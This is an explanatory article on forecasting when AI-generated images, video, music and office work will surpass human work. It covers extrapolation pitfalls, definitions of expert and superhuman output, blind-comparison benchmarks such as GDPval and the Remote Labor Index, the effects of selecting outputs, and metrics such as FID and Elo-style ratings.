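# Forecasting when AI output will surpass human work from the trend in one generative domain

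## The forecast in outline and the image-generation record behind it

Some forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human work start from its record in one kind of output, most often images. The forecaster extends that record to the point where AI passes human work, then infers a date for another kind of output, such as songs, feature films, computer programs or translations. A few forecasters chart dates for several kinds of output together, as the venture-capital firm Sequoia did in 2022. Others predict only the direction and rough speed of progress.

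### The inference in five steps

An error can enter at any step, so it helps to follow one example all the way through. The numbers below are invented.

1. Choose a *human line*, the level of human performance that the trend must pass for the forecast event to count as having happened. The forecaster in this example asks when generated portraits will be as good as those of a professional photographer.
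2. Choose a measure. Viewers see a generated portrait next to one by the photographer and pick the better. The measure is the share of pairs in which they pick the generated one, and the human line lies at 50%.
3. Fit a curve. The share is 10% in 2014, 18% in 2015, 26% in 2016 and 34% in 2017, which gives a straight line that rises 8 points a year.
4. Read off the *crossing date*, the date at which the fitted trend reaches the human line. The line gets to 50% in 2019.
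5. Carry the result to another kind of output. In 2017 viewers prefer generated film clips to professional ones in 10% of pairs, so clips are three years behind portraits. If they also gain 8 points a year, they reach 50% in 2022.

The 2019 date is based on measurements of portraits, but the 2022 date for clips also depends on the assumption that clips improve as fast as portraits did. If clips improved by 4 points a year instead, their date would be 2027, and the forecaster could not determine which rate is right by collecting more data on portraits.

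A *generative domain* is one kind of output that AI systems produce, such as portraits or film clips. The *source domain* is the one whose past progress supplies the trend, and the *target domain* is the one whose future the forecaster wants to date. If someone uses progress in portraits to forecast film clips, portraits are the source and film clips are the target. A forecast from images to better images involves only one domain and extends only to the crossing date. It can still be wrong, because the trend may change or the measure may miss what people value in a picture, but later images will provide evidence from the same domain to correct it. A forecast from images to films or novels also needs a separate reason to think that the two kinds of output improve at related speeds.

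Forecasts of both sorts draw on a small stock of technical terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The highest value a measure can reach, or the level at which a curve flattens | A test with marks in per cent stops at 100, however good the system |
| Paired-comparison rating | A score, such as Elo, computed from which of two outputs people prefer | Viewers compare two posters for the same concert, and the score of the winning system goes up |
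| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | A statistical distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones; lower is closer | A thousand generated bedrooms that resemble, as a set, a thousand photographed ones have a low FID |
| Time to Edit (TTE) | The seconds per word that a professional translator spends checking and correcting a machine translation | Twenty minutes on a text of 600 words is a TTE of 2 seconds |
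| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate | A model that completes half of the programming jobs that take a skilled person one hour has a 50% time horizon of one hour |
| Doubling time | How long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double | A time horizon that grows from one hour to two between January and May has a doubling time of four months |
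| Backtest | A forecast made only from data up to a past date and scored against what followed | A forecaster fits a curve to data up to 2018 and compares its value for 2022 with the 2022 measurement |
| Pooling | Estimating one domain's trend partly from the trends of other domains | With only two measurements of generated music, a forecaster takes part of the slope from images and speech |

### Image generation from 2014 to 2026

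Images are an appealing source domain partly because the record of progress fits on one page. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) printed four synthetic faces from research papers of 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2017. Their report dealt with the harm that people might do with AI systems available then or plausible within five years. They call the newest synthetic images "nearly indistinguishable from photographs" and those of a few years earlier crude. They add that people could use systems able to generate images, text and audio to impersonate others online. They also treat the recent results as early indicators of what AI might do more widely, a cautious extrapolation beyond images that gives no date.

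All four faces came from variations on the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks that learn together. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image came from the generator or from a collection of real photographs. The generator improves by learning to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

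The systems that made image generation famous used a different method, called diffusion. Developers add random noise to pictures and train a model to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each of many steps. A text-to-image system adds a network that converts a written request into numbers, which guide each step towards a picture that fits the request.

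OpenAI announced one such system, DALL·E 2, in April 2022, and Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen followed within months. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who wrote about the year on his blog that autumn, credits the jump in quality to diffusion and a technique called classifier-free guidance. With this technique, the model makes one prediction with the written request and one without it, and the system exaggerates the difference. Someone soon won a state fair's art contest with a Midjourney picture, and most of the art sites that had to choose a policy on generated images refused them.

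Irpan then extended his forecast beyond images. He argued that diffusion is not specific to images because it is a general way of learning to match one probability distribution to another. It also needs a great deal of human-made material, and people had uploaded plenty of audio and video as well as pictures. He cited an existing text-to-audio system, along with generators of 3D objects and video that built on image models. He placed the technology about a third of the way up an S-shaped curve and expected at least two more years of obvious improvements. He also expected that for every five problems that turned out harder than people thought, one would turn out easier. His curve had no units and no line marking human performance, so it gives no date for AI surpassing humans that can be checked. He was right about the direction of video generation, which had become a consumer product by 2026.

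The most useful account of late 2026 is IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology news site. It gives the rankings for 23 to 29 November on Arena, a website where people vote between the outputs of unnamed systems. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led the image table with a rating of 1430, from more than 83,000 votes. A similar academic site, *GenAI Arena* (2024), had collected about 9,000 votes in total across 35 models in seven months. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led the video table with 1540, and systems from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba held fifth to seventh place.

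These systems accept several kinds of input and revise their output on request. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), a user can start from reference photographs or a rough drawing, then ask for successive changes that leave the rest of the picture as it was. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes the same process for video, in which the user supplies any mix of text, images, video and voice recordings and then edits the resulting clip in conversation. Both are company announcements, so their claims about quality warrant some skepticism. Use has grown. OpenAI counted more than 3 billion images a week in September 2026, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the figure at 4 billion in November.

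Video models still make short clips. eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* (2026) dates Gemini Omni to May 2026, and Google advertised version 1.1 Flash as making 10-second videos with sound. By November the standard length across the field was 15 to 30 seconds, if gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), a second-hand summary of another site's ranking, is correct. A 90-minute film would take 180 clips of 30 seconds each, with characters, places and plot consistent across them. Ratings of single clips don't measure that consistency.

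### Why a row of pictures persuades, and what it leaves out

Anyone can judge the row of faces in Brundage and colleagues without a unit of measurement or any knowledge of neural networks. Readers take in four years of research at a glance and can hardly help imagining the next picture. Four novels or four symphonies by successive systems would take days to compare, and readers would disagree about the order. The ease of comparing images probably explains much of the preference for them as a source domain, but it has little to do with whether they are a good guide to anything else.

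The row of faces is ordered by year but has no scale for quality, unlike the ImageNet chart beside it. ImageNet tests how well systems sort photographs into categories, and the best systems on the chart go from about 70% correct to 98% in roughly half a decade, passing a human benchmark of 95%. A reader can find the year of the crossing on the chart and see that only two percentage points remain below the ceiling. The faces don't show whether the improvement from 2016 to 2017 was larger or smaller than the one from 2014 to 2015, so steady, accelerating and slowing progress all fit the four pictures, and each would give a different crossing date. Also, if the face from 2017 could nearly pass for a photograph, a face from 2018 had little room to look better.

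Failed samples are missing too. Each paper contributes one face, and a reader cannot tell how many worse ones its system produced. Linearity's *GPT Image 2.6 vs Seedream 5.5 vs Nano Banana* (2026) illustrates how much this can still hide. The company, which sells design software, gave the same four requests to five current image models in December 2026 and published the first result each time. One request was for a festival poster with two exact lines of text. Two models spelled every character correctly. The other three returned pictures with no words, including GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, a version of which had ranked second in Arena's image table the week before. Linearity has an interest in the result, because customers type the headline separately in its product, and one attempt per model is a tiny sample. The company also notes that Sunburst had written poster text on other occasions, so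 whether Sunburst appeared able to letter a poster in a row of single pictures would depend on which attempt was shown.

The line for human work is harder to draw. Readers judge the faces against photographs, which show what a person looks like but give little evidence of how well a portraitist or an illustrator works. A forecaster needs another standard to date when AI will surpass human artists. Arena's tables do not provide one, since they rank AI systems only against each other. IT之家 adds that the ratings reflect users' preferences and that scores from different tables are not comparable, so the 1540 for video and the 1430 for images do not mean that video is ahead.

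Even image generation includes more than one domain. According to Brundage and colleagues, synthetic faces were close to photographs in 2017. Systems that made good pictures of whatever a user described reached the public in 2022 and used a different method. A forecast for pictures in general that extrapolated the trend in faces would have relied on evidence about one narrow subject, in which the eyes and mouth are in roughly the same place in every picture.

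Brundage and colleagues warned against reading too much into their examples. They did not expect any particular task to advance quickly just because others had, and they noted that much of robotics had changed far less. They also suspected that researchers study some tasks widely because those tasks are unusually tractable. This concern is stronger for the domain a forecaster extrapolates from, because forecasters tend to pick one with a striking record. If images became the usual choice for that reason, image generation has likely improved faster than most of the domains to which forecasters apply its trend.

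## What counts as expert or superhuman output

In the hypothetical portrait forecast, the forecaster set the bar at work as good as a professional photographer's and had viewers pick the better of two pictures. The forecaster could also have asked whether viewers can tell which picture is generated, or whether a magazine would pay to print the generated one. The same pictures can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the date when AI reaches the bar depends on the test.

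### Five human lines

Suppose a publisher needs 24 illustrations for a children's book. A forecaster could use any of these standards, which run roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

1. **Indistinguishable from human work.** People who see generated and hand-made illustrations mixed together sort them no better than by guessing.
2. **Better than average work.** People prefer the generated illustration to one by a typical person who draws.
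3. **Better than professional work.** They prefer it to one by a working illustrator.
4. **Better than the best human work.** They prefer it to one by the most accomplished illustrators.
5. **Accepted as a finished job.** The publisher takes delivery of all 24 illustrations, at the right size and with the same fox on every page, and nobody has to repair them.

"Expert" usually means something like the third line and "superhuman" something like the fourth. A forecast that AI will "surpass humans" could refer to any line from the second onwards.

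The order is only approximate. Viewers may immediately recognise that a picture is generated and still prefer it, so a system can pass the second line without passing the first. The difficulty of the fifth line depends on the job. A café that needs a simple logo may accept one that no jury would rank with the best. The publisher may love the generated style but still reject the set because the fox changes colour on page nine.

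Some systems passed the first line early. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent survey of AI progress in five skills, people in experiments could not tell pictures made by the Creative Adversarial Network, a 2017 system, from human art. This is weaker evidence of artistic ability than it seems, because someone who can't tell a machine's abstract canvas from a painter's may know little about abstract art. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) raise the same problem with the Turing test, in which a person converses by text and guesses whether the other party is a machine. They write that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool.

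Claims that AI output is superhuman are easy to make but hard to test. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rates AI at static visual art as "Superhuman (but requires human input)" and dates the rise from above average to superhuman from 2014, when GANs appeared, to 2021, when OpenAI announced the first DALL-E. Neither date is based on a comparison with human artists, which the survey acknowledges is difficult because no art comes from AI alone. For ImageNet, the survey uses a numerical standard, counting a system as superhuman when it makes half as many errors as people. A forecaster who applied the seven-year interval for art to music would be extrapolating from start and end dates that nobody had measured.

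### Where the Levels of AGI put image generators

Morris and colleagues made the best-known attempt to define "expert" and "superhuman" AI. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks, but their scale also covers "narrow" systems that do one clearly defined task or set of tasks. Level 0 is software without AI, such as a calculator. The other levels compare AI systems with people.

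| Level | Definition | Narrow systems placed there in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri; the best language models at short essays and simple code |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generators Imagen and DALL·E 2; the grammar checker Grammarly |
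| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue; AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all people | The chess program Stockfish; AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins |

Morris and colleagues rate DALL·E 2 as Expert on this scale, two levels below the superhuman rating that the survey gave its weaker predecessor. A forecaster using the survey would conclude that AI output became superhuman in 2021, while one using the scale would conclude that it still wasn't in 2023. Neither rating comes from a test. Morris and colleagues call theirs approximate and write that unambiguous ratings would need a standard set of tasks.

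The percentiles also depend on who counts as skilled. For English writing, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. The right group for pictures is less clear, since nearly everyone can draw a little. Suppose that 1,000 people in a town draw, and that the 20 professionals among them are better than everyone else. A system at the 90th percentile of the 1,000 matches the hundredth-best person, who is an amateur. A system at the 99th percentile matches the tenth-best, who is a middling professional, so its pictures are Exceptional among people who draw but only Competent among professionals.

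*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult" as its standard. That may be sensible for general intelligence, but it's a low standard in a specialised domain. Most well-educated adults can't score a film, so a system could match them at composition and still be of no use to a director.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection to the other half of the scale, which sorts systems as either narrow or general. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead proposes graded levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. They write about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, but the objection also applies to image generation. A single "Expert" label covers portraits, diagrams and posters, even though Linearity's test of poster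 lettering showed that current image models can differ a lot on one narrow request.

Morris and colleagues also argue that demonstrating an ability should be enough, even if nobody uses the system, because legal and social barriers can keep a capable system out of use. On this view, a chart hit or a released film is an awkward benchmark for human-level work, because it also depends on marketing and contracts.

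### Blind comparisons with trained people

A better way to rank a system against people is a blind comparison, in which judges see work by both without knowing which is which. The result depends on the judges, the people whose work the system's is compared with, and the task.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared fiction by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with fiction by writers trained in programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree for creative writers in the United States. The writers and AI systems produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Nobel and Booker laureates. Twenty-eight MFA-trained readers and a group of college-educated general readers judged the passages. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

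The AI passages came from either in-context prompting, which puts all the guidance in the request, or fine-tuning, which first trains the model further on the books of the author it is to imitate. Both groups of readers preferred the fine-tuned passages to those by the human experts. General readers preferred them by a wider margin, and the difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021 for fidelity to the author's style and p < 0.0001 for quality). A forecaster who asks general readers would therefore tend to get an earlier crossing date than one who asks trained writers. Claims that machine translation has reached human parity also depend on who the judges are.

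How the passages were produced mattered as much for detection. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning made machine text nearly indistinguishable from human text, at least to that software. Someone using an ordinary chatbot would not have seen this result.

This is strong evidence that AI had passed the third line for short literary imitation by 2025. It doesn't show that AI had passed the fourth, because AI competed against MFA-trained writers rather than the 50 authors being imitated, and imitating a Nobel laureate is a different task from writing as well as one. We can also infer little from it about whole books. A novel of 90,000 words is as long as 200 of these passages, and readers of a single passage can't tell whether the plot holds together.

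*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, applied blind comparison to office work. It covered 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks included producing slide decks, spreadsheets and legal documents, and took an expert seven hours on average. Human graders judged the output for 220 of these tasks.

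For each of these tasks, graders from the same occupation read the request and ranked the unlabelled results, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The researchers ran every AI model three times on each task and had three graders judge each result, so the scores describe typical attempts rather than the best ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

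The comparison was not perfectly blind, because some graders could have guessed which work was AI-generated. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude's work still won or tied almost half the time, so AI output can come close to professional work in people's preferences while remaining recognisable.

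*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the top GDPval score had risen to 74% by February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached that score by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. The ordinary GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, won 50% and tied 21%, for a total of 71%. Counting ties puts the ordinary GPT-5.2 well past the threshold of "at least as good as the professional in most cases", but its wins alone put it exactly at the threshold of "better in most cases".

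"Superhuman" is also hard to define when people have to judge the output. When two of the human graders in Patwardhan and colleagues' study judged the same work, they agreed 71% of the time. With so much disagreement, even the best professional in the world would lose some comparisons, so a system can't be expected to win all of them. Chess doesn't have this problem because the rules determine who won. Anyone forecasting superhuman pictures or prose has to specify which people the system must beat and how often.

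### Whole paid jobs

The fifth line has its own test, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork. They range from product animation and architectural drawings to sound editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few cost over $10,000. The AI agent gets the client's original brief and input files, and must produce every file the client asked for.

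Three evaluators compare the AI's result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the human version. The evaluators agreed in 94.4% of cases, much more often than GDPval's graders, probably because most of the AI work was plainly unacceptable. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

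At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent supplied 8 seconds of video when the client wanted 8 minutes, and some houses looked different from one view to another. The few successes were mostly in creative work, including logos, advertisements, sound effects for a video game, and separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment.

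Scores have since risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 4.17% in early 2026, and Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% by the middle of the year, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public ranking kept by one of the test's two developers. In October 2026 Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. Opus 5.5 had succeeded on 51 projects and Astra on 50.

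Better models may not account for the whole rise. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the other developer, the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes how the agents are now run. They have up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent plays a demanding client and sends the work back for revision. Brand and Burnham report that the earliest tests had a one-hour limit. More time was not enough by itself, since they add that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with a much longer limit and better software.

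A bathroom design from this round illustrates the difference between an attractive picture and a finished job. The client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic renderings of the redesigned room. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking rendering made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. Someone who saw only the picture might well have preferred it to a human designer's, without knowing that it didn't match the model.

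The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which mostly failed to notice problems of this kind. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. The organisation displays three deliverables from Fable 5, the strongest of the three models in that round, and writes that none of them would be accepted as finished work.

### One system, several lines

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71% of comparisons on GDPval, but its work passed on only 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index run used a different setting, medium effort, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 70 points. In February 2026, the best scores of any system on the two tests were 74% and about 4%. A forecaster could have cited GDPval to claim that AI had overtaken professionals, or the Remote Labor Index to claim that it could do almost none of their work.

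Both tests count a result as a success if it is at least as good as a professional's, so most of the difference must come from the work itself and how evaluators look at it. Brand and Burnham point out that Remote Labor Index projects take people longer than GDPval tasks, 29 hours on average against 7, and mostly call for visual or audio output, whereas GDPval mostly involves research and writing. The type of output looks like the stronger explanation. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional, the success rate did not fall as the hours rose and, if anything, rose slightly. Models can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

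That example also shows that "music" is too broad to have a single crossing date. An agent that can isolate a singer's voice to a professional standard may be unable to write down the tune. "Images" is too broad for the same reason. At the Remote Labor Index's launch, agents made acceptable logos but drew floor plans that did not match the client's sketch.

A single test can give different results depending on what is counted. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* reports that the leader on Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 knowledge-work tasks, is Gemini 4 Carbon, which scores 77.4% but passes 45.9% of the tasks. The difference suggests that much of its unsuccessful work is partly right. This is encouraging for someone who plans to finish the work by hand, but a client who expects a completed job still gets one less than half the time.

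Patwardhan and colleagues examine that kind of partial help. In one scenario, an expert asks a model for a result, checks it, asks again if it isn't good enough, and does the task personally if no attempt succeeds. They estimate that this can save time and money compared with the expert working alone. A system can provide these savings well before it reaches the fifth line, so a forecast of when AI becomes useful in a profession should give an earlier date than a forecast of when it can deliver without help.

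Even a high score on either test would not show that a system can do everything most professions require. Brand and Burnham note that the agents receive one complete set of instructions and never have to find out what a client really wants. They expect a system with top scores to change jobs by adding more delegation and checking, but not to replace the people who hold them. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions omitted some context.

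### Selection by a human operator

People often judge image generators by pictures that somebody chose. If one picture in five is good, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one good picture is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If a model produces a good picture in 20% of attempts, the chance of getting at least one is 67% with five attempts, 89% with ten and 99% with twenty. The model is no better on the twentieth attempt than on the first. Somebody also has to recognise the good picture, because picking one of the ten at random would still give a good one only 20% of the time. The improvement from 20% to 89% therefore comes from the operator's judgement and patience.

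The calculation assumes that attempts succeed independently of one another. Suppose instead that half of all requests are easy, with a 40% success rate, and the other half are impossible for the model. One picture in five is still good on average, but choosing the best of ten attempts now gives a good picture for almost every easy request and none of the impossible ones, or about 50% of all requests.

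*I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, a 2022 blog post about image generators, describes a bet whose terms allowed selection among outputs. It lists five requests, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, in pixel art. The system makes ten images for each request, and the blogger wins if at least one of the ten is correct in every detail for three of the five requests. The required success rate per image is low. If all five requests are equally hard and attempts are independent, a system that gets 6.7% of its images right has a 50% chance of producing a correct one among ten, and therefore a 50% chance of winning the bet. The bet is a reasonable test of whether a system can ever draw the scene, but a poor test of whether it can do so reliably.

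A person also chose to submit the Midjourney picture that won a state fair contest, which Irpan mentioned, and the jury did not see the rejected pictures. Operators can do more than choose a picture. *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, which a GAN produced in 2018, sold at auction for $432,500. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, people who make art with GANs select the training pictures, design and train the network, and process its output.

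Human artists also select their best work. A photographer may take hundreds of frames to publish one, and this is accepted practice. Selection is fair if the question is whether people who use AI produce better pictures than people who don't, but it's misleading if the forecast concerns AI without a skilled operator, or a service that has to deliver thousands of unchecked pictures.

Software can now do some of the choosing. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues had a system produce four versions of each result and used GPT-5 to pick the best. Gains from such selection count as the AI system's own, although each finished piece costs more to produce. But the picker must be reliable, which is hard to achieve for complicated work, as shown by the AI judge that passed nearly three times too many of GPT-5.5's projects.

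Selecting the best outputs also distorts a trend. Suppose a model improves from 20% good pictures to 40%. The chance of at least one good picture in ten rises from 89% to 99%, so a chart of selected results shows a small gain even though the model now produces good pictures twice as often. If the human level is 50%, the selected results passed it when only 6.7% of pictures were good, while single attempts, at 40%, are still ten points below it.

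## How the quality of generated output is measured over time

To plot a trend, a forecaster needs scores on the same measure for systems from different years. Software can compare a set of generated images with real ones, people can choose between images from two systems, or a grader can check whether an image contains what the user asked for. Researchers use versions of these methods for video and music too.

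### Fréchet Inception Distance

Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) to evaluate GANs without human judges. Inception, a network trained to recognise what ImageNet photographs show, converts each real or generated image into a long list of numbers called features. The formula then compares the two sets of features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

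The terms numbered 1 describe the real images, and those numbered 2 describe the generated ones.

- μ is the average of each feature over a set. The first part of the formula subtracts one list of averages from the other, squares the differences and adds them up.
- Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies within a set and how far each pair of features varies together.
- Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. This second part is zero if both sets vary in the same way, and grows as their variation differs.

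With a single feature, the FID formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 in real photographs. If one generator's images have an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 3, its FID is 2² + 0² = 4. If a second generator's images have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, its FID is 0² + 2² = 4. The two get the same score, although the first generator's pictures are varied but slightly off on average and the second's are typical but too alike. *CADMA* (2026) criticises FID because a better score doesn't show whether the pictures became more faithful, more diverse or both. Some researchers therefore report the two qualities separately.

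The best possible FID is 0, which means that the features of the real and generated sets have the same averages and covariances. Suppose the real set consists of holiday snapshots and a new generator makes pictures that everyone prefers to them. If the better light and composition shift the features away from those of the snapshots, the FID gets worse. Replacing the snapshots with the work of great photographers would only change what the generator has to resemble. FID can therefore measure progress towards matching the data, but no FID value means "better than human", so a curve fitted to it can't give a date for surpassing people.

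A score that compares only averages and covariances is not a strict test of whether generated images are indistinguishable from real ones, because two sets can match on both and still look different. A generator could also get a nearly perfect score by copying its training pictures, if the real set contains them. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, found that models memorised pictures from CIFAR10, a collection of small, simple images, but not necessarily from the more complex ImageNet.

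FID values from different papers may not be comparable. FID depends heavily on the number of images, and *Neural Approximate Mirror Maps for Constrained Diffusion Models* (2024) describes using 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images as standard practice. *TRIG* (2026) summarises two further problems. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu showed in 2022 that resizing and compressing the images changes the score, and Chong and Forsyth showed in 2020 that the error from using a finite sample differs between models. An apparent improvement from one year to the next could come partly from how researchers processed the images.

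Stein and colleagues compared 17 measures with human judgements and found that FID and other common measures missed some of the realism people saw in diffusion models. A trend in FID would therefore have understated the gain from the move to diffusion, the method behind the image generators of 2022. Stein and colleagues recommended extracting the features with DINOv2, a network that learns from images without human labels. In 2024 Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which replaces Inception with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. It also uses a distance that does not assume bell-shaped distributions. CMMD still measures closeness to real images, so it can't measure superhuman quality either.

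Researchers still use FID despite these criticisms. *CADMA* (November 2026) describes it as the dominant benchmark for comparing sets of images, and also lists CMMD and several scores for single images. Researchers also continue to propose replacements, such as the Monge Inception Distance (2026), cited in *What FID Hides* (2026).

The direct counterpart for music is the Fréchet Audio Distance, which applies the same calculation to features of sound recordings. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) cites Kilgour and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018 to evaluate music enhancement algorithms. A low value means that the generated recordings resemble the real ones as a set, but it is only weak evidence that people would want to listen to any one of them again.

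### Ratings from paired comparisons

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems, but grades can miss differences in quality. *AIGV-Assessor* (Wang, Duan et al., 2025) gives an example in which 20 viewers judged two generated videos. Sixteen rated one video "excellent" and 15 gave the other the same grade, yet all 20 preferred the same video when they had to choose. People have different standards for "excellent" but can often agree on which of two clips is better.

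A paired-comparison rating converts such choices into a scale. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, the expected share of comparisons that it wins is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their comparisons, rising to about 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. Leaderboards usually calculate the ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings whose predicted win rates best fit all the votes. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A beats C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

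Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes how one image leaderboard works. The company, which benchmarks AI models, generates one image per request at each model's default settings, so no one can generate several and pick the best. Screened evaluators see two images that different models made from the same request, in random positions and without the models' names. They must look at both for a minimum time before choosing between them.

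Only the differences between ratings matter. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. Artificial Analysis sets the image model FLUX.2 [dev] at 1000, and Arena calls adjusting its scores to the range of chess ratings "purely cosmetic". The size of a point also depends on how the ratings are calculated. In a 2025 table from the data company Rapidata, GPT-4o leads DALL·E 3 by 282 points in the Bradley–Terry column and by 94 in the Elo column.

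Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, like Arena's tables, ranks only AI models, so it has no human baseline. In late September 2026, its highest-rated model was GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, at 1195. If the company also hired illustrators to answer the same requests, and evaluators preferred their work to FLUX.2 [dev]'s 76% of the time, the illustrators would be rated about 1200 and Sunburst would have nearly caught up with them. If the illustrators won 91% of the time, they would be rated 1400, and Sunburst would beat them in only about one comparison in four. The published table is compatible with both scenarios. Time to Edit and time horizons don't have this problem, because they measure AI in units of human working time.

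### Changes in the models, prompts and voters

Arena's image table is reasonably good evidence of progress over a single year. On 12 October 2025 the site, then called LMArena, ranked Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 first among 27 models, with a rating of 1161 (*Text-to-Image Arena*, 2025). In mid-November 2026 it listed 86 models, and the top rating was 1428. HunyuanImage 3.0 had dropped to 37th, but its rating had hardly changed, at 1151, so the scale had stayed fairly stable. The rating formula predicts that the new leader would beat HunyuanImage 3.0 about 83% of the time.

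Video shows a similar pattern. The top rating in Arena's table rose from 1381 in March 2026 to 1515 in September, while the lowest-rated model, from Genmo AI, went from 999 to 1006. A 134-point lead corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons, so the six-month gain was clear but moderate.

Comparing Artificial Analysis ratings across dates can be badly misleading. In June 2026 the company gave GPT Image 2 a rating of 1339, based on votes by users of its site. In the September table the same model had 1171, which is 168 points lower, although it had not become worse. The company fixed FLUX.2 [dev] at 1000 in the September table, and its current method relies on its own evaluators and a new set of prompts.

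Subtracting a constant doesn't correct the series either. In June, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 and GPT Image 1.5 were both at 1265. By September, HiDream was 85 points behind, so evaluators would choose GPT Image 1.5 about 62% of the time. The same happened on a smaller scale with video. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) at 1093 and another model at exactly 1000, but the current *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* sets Kling at 1000 as the reference. In June the site also listed HappyHorse-1.0 at 1211 for video with sound and 1357 for silent video, because each table has its own pool of opponents.

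A new model's rating can be unstable even when the rating method stays the same. OpenAI's top image entry was rated 1264 in LMArena's table of 16 December 2025, after 8,871 votes, and 1243 in the table of 9 January, after 30,369. The fall was three times the stated margin of 7 points. *A New Top Banana* (2026), a blog post on a Duke University site, put GPT Image 2's lead on Arena at over 240 points in late April. On 5 June the lead was 112 points. New rivals may explain part of that drop, but a forecaster who records ratings in launch week risks overestimating the rate of improvement.

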